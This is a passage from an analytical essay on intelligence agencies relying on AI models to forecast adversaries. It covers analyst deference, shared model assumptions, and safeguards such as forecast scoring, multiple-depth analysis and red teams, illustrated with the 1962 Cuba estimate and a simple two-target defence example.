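Analysts who defer halfway to the model become noticeably more accurate, so each has a good reason to keep using it. But the group's average becomes less than half as accurate as before.

The comparison favors human analysts by treating their errors as independent, which they never fully are. Kent describes the Cuba estimate as passing through eight or more stages of review, and the assumption about Khrushchev survived all of them. Heavy deference to a model would also be justified if the model were accurate enough. In this example, its typical error would have to be below 0.22 for complete deference to give better results than relying on 20 independent analysts.

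In 1962 the CIA's director, John McCone, thought the Soviets would risk putting missiles in Cuba and, according to Smith, said so to a White House group on 10 August. He held this view even though his senior analysts disagreed and the early photographs showed no missiles. Scholars differ on whether his dissent holds any general lesson, and it would prove little if it was a lucky guess. But an agency whose analysts all start from the same draft may get fewer dissents, including correct ones.

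Using several models should help if they make different mistakes. Fortune (2024) quotes Mulchandani as saying that the CIA was trying all the major models without committing to any. Ellis has since said that the agency wants multiple vendors so that no single company can constrain it. Both were talking about performance and supply, not whether the models judge things differently. Models from different companies may still share assumptions because they learn from much of the same text.

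Analysts' deference to AI could be hard to notice. Ellis promised that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". But a busy reader may read only the key judgments, the short conclusions at the front of an assessment that state what the adversary intends. The same tools are also supposed to compare drafts with the agency's standards. If one model both writes a judgment and checks it, an assumption missed in the draft will probably be missed in the review. No agency appears to have published how often its analysts overrule the AI.

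An adversary may consult the model too. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports Anthropic's finding that an Iran-linked group used Claude to try to target US naval forces. Central Command has also used Claude, so people on opposing sides have worked with models from the same company, although neither case shows one side using Claude to predict the other.

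If adversaries followed the model's own advice, projection would become more accurate. But an adversary could also ask the model what the defender should do and prepare for the answer. In the two-target example, an attacker who knows that the defender will guard the second target can hit the first every time, for a loss of 10. With the equilibrium mix, the defender still loses only 3.75 on average, as long as the attacker can't find out which target the defender has picked that day. A model that tends to give everyone the same answer therefore makes defenders who follow it easier to exploit, even when the answer is clever.

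### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The easiest safeguard is to describe the adversary in the prompt and supply its record. A description clearly changes what models expect, but it doesn't ensure that they are right. The case for supplying a record is weaker. Models often misread the records of simple opponents, and in Payne's nuclear games they sometimes trusted past behaviour too much. Kent's analysts did too. They knew the Soviet record very well, and when they considered whether the Soviets would put missiles in Cuba, that record "shouted out its negative". A record helps most when the analyst also asks what has changed since.

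Analysts can also ask the model what it expects the adversary to do before asking for a recommendation. Rubinstein and Salant found that people project somewhat less when they estimate other people's choices before making their own. Nobody seems to have tested whether the order has the same effect on a model's assessment of an adversary. Even if it doesn't, asking first leaves a written forecast that someone can dispute or score. However, a model's stated belief may differ from the information it uses.

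Running the analysis at several assumed depths is the most direct response to uncertainty about how far an adversary thinks. Kent disliked estimates that list everything an adversary might do, because they give a planner nothing to act on. Smith reports that senior policymakers have asked for multiple scenarios since at least the mid-1990s. The two-target example suggests how to meet Kent's objection. Suppose the attacker is either the shallow type, who goes for the first target 80% of the time, or the deeper type, who does so 20% of the time. If b is the probability of the shallow type, the chance of an attack on the first target is

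0.2 + 0.6b

Guarding the first target is better whenever this exceeds 0.375, which happens when b is above about 0.29. The defender only has to judge whether the deeper type is more than about 71% likely, not how deeply the attacker thinks. This is arithmetic, not a field test, and real options rarely come with such tidy numbers. But if a recommendation stays the same at every plausible depth, the planner can stop worrying about depth. If it changes, the planner knows that the attacker's depth of reasoning deserves more intelligence collection.

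Scoring forecasts against outcomes is the only safeguard here that measures the error itself. If a model gives a 20% chance to each of 100 separate events, 20 should happen, give or take four. If 30 happen, the model's estimates are very probably too low. Kent's office alone produced 50 to 80 estimates a year, so a large agency could build a useful sample within a few years, though much more slowly for any single adversary. The same record would show whether the model errs towards predicting what it would do itself.

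Acting on a warning can prevent the event it predicted, though. Jeremiah believed that the United States had probably averted an Indian test in 1995 or 1996 by confronting India with what it knew. If he was right, a forecast that India was about to test would have been correct and useful but scored as wrong. Scorers therefore have to record what the government did in response to each forecast.

Red teams have a long history and a doubtful record. Kent describes an intelligence service that set up a mock Kremlin staff, which included some former Communists. Its members soon produced "impeccable Marxist solutions" to Soviet problems that, Kent says, no actual Soviet leader would have considered. A language model playing a foreign leader could easily fail in the same way, by giving answers that fit the leader's published doctrine better than the leader's own decisions do. One sceptic's anecdote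 isn't a fair test of red teams, but it shows that a convincing role-play can be a poor forecast.

A red team can also challenge the assessor's assumptions instead of imitating the enemy. Garinet and Murphy (2026), in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, cite the British Ministry of Defence's handbook for this broader purpose and propose training officers against AI-generated adversaries. They present AI as a way to vary scenarios and surprise students, which is a more modest aim than predicting what a particular government will do. A surprising opponent can be good training even if no real adversary would behave like it.

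Smith recommends that analysts use structured techniques such as analysis of competing hypotheses, in which they list rival explanations and check each piece of evidence against all of them. Smith argues that knowing about a mental trap isn't enough to avoid it. Kent fell into this one even though he had insisted that the first rule of estimating is to see the world through the other side's eyes. In Krueger and Clement's experiment, students kept projecting even after they were warned about the bias.

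These techniques may not work. Smith doesn't test them, and the analysts of 1962 had already considered and rejected the correct hypothesis. Checking the evidence against it again would have helped only if they had also questioned their belief that Moscow understood the American mood. An analyst who judges each piece of evidence by whether a sensible government would act that way will repeat the same projection in every comparison, and so will a model that fills in the comparisons. Smith's suggestion of an explicit check on assumptions addresses this problem more directly, and might even have led Washington to tell the Soviets plainly how it felt about Castro.

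Jeremiah's main remedy was to bring in outsiders, including people who had lived in the country concerned, and "diversion thinkers" who would draw a different conclusion from the same evidence. He expected some CIA analysts to reply that they had done this on India. He said they had still reached the same conclusion as they had for the past decade.
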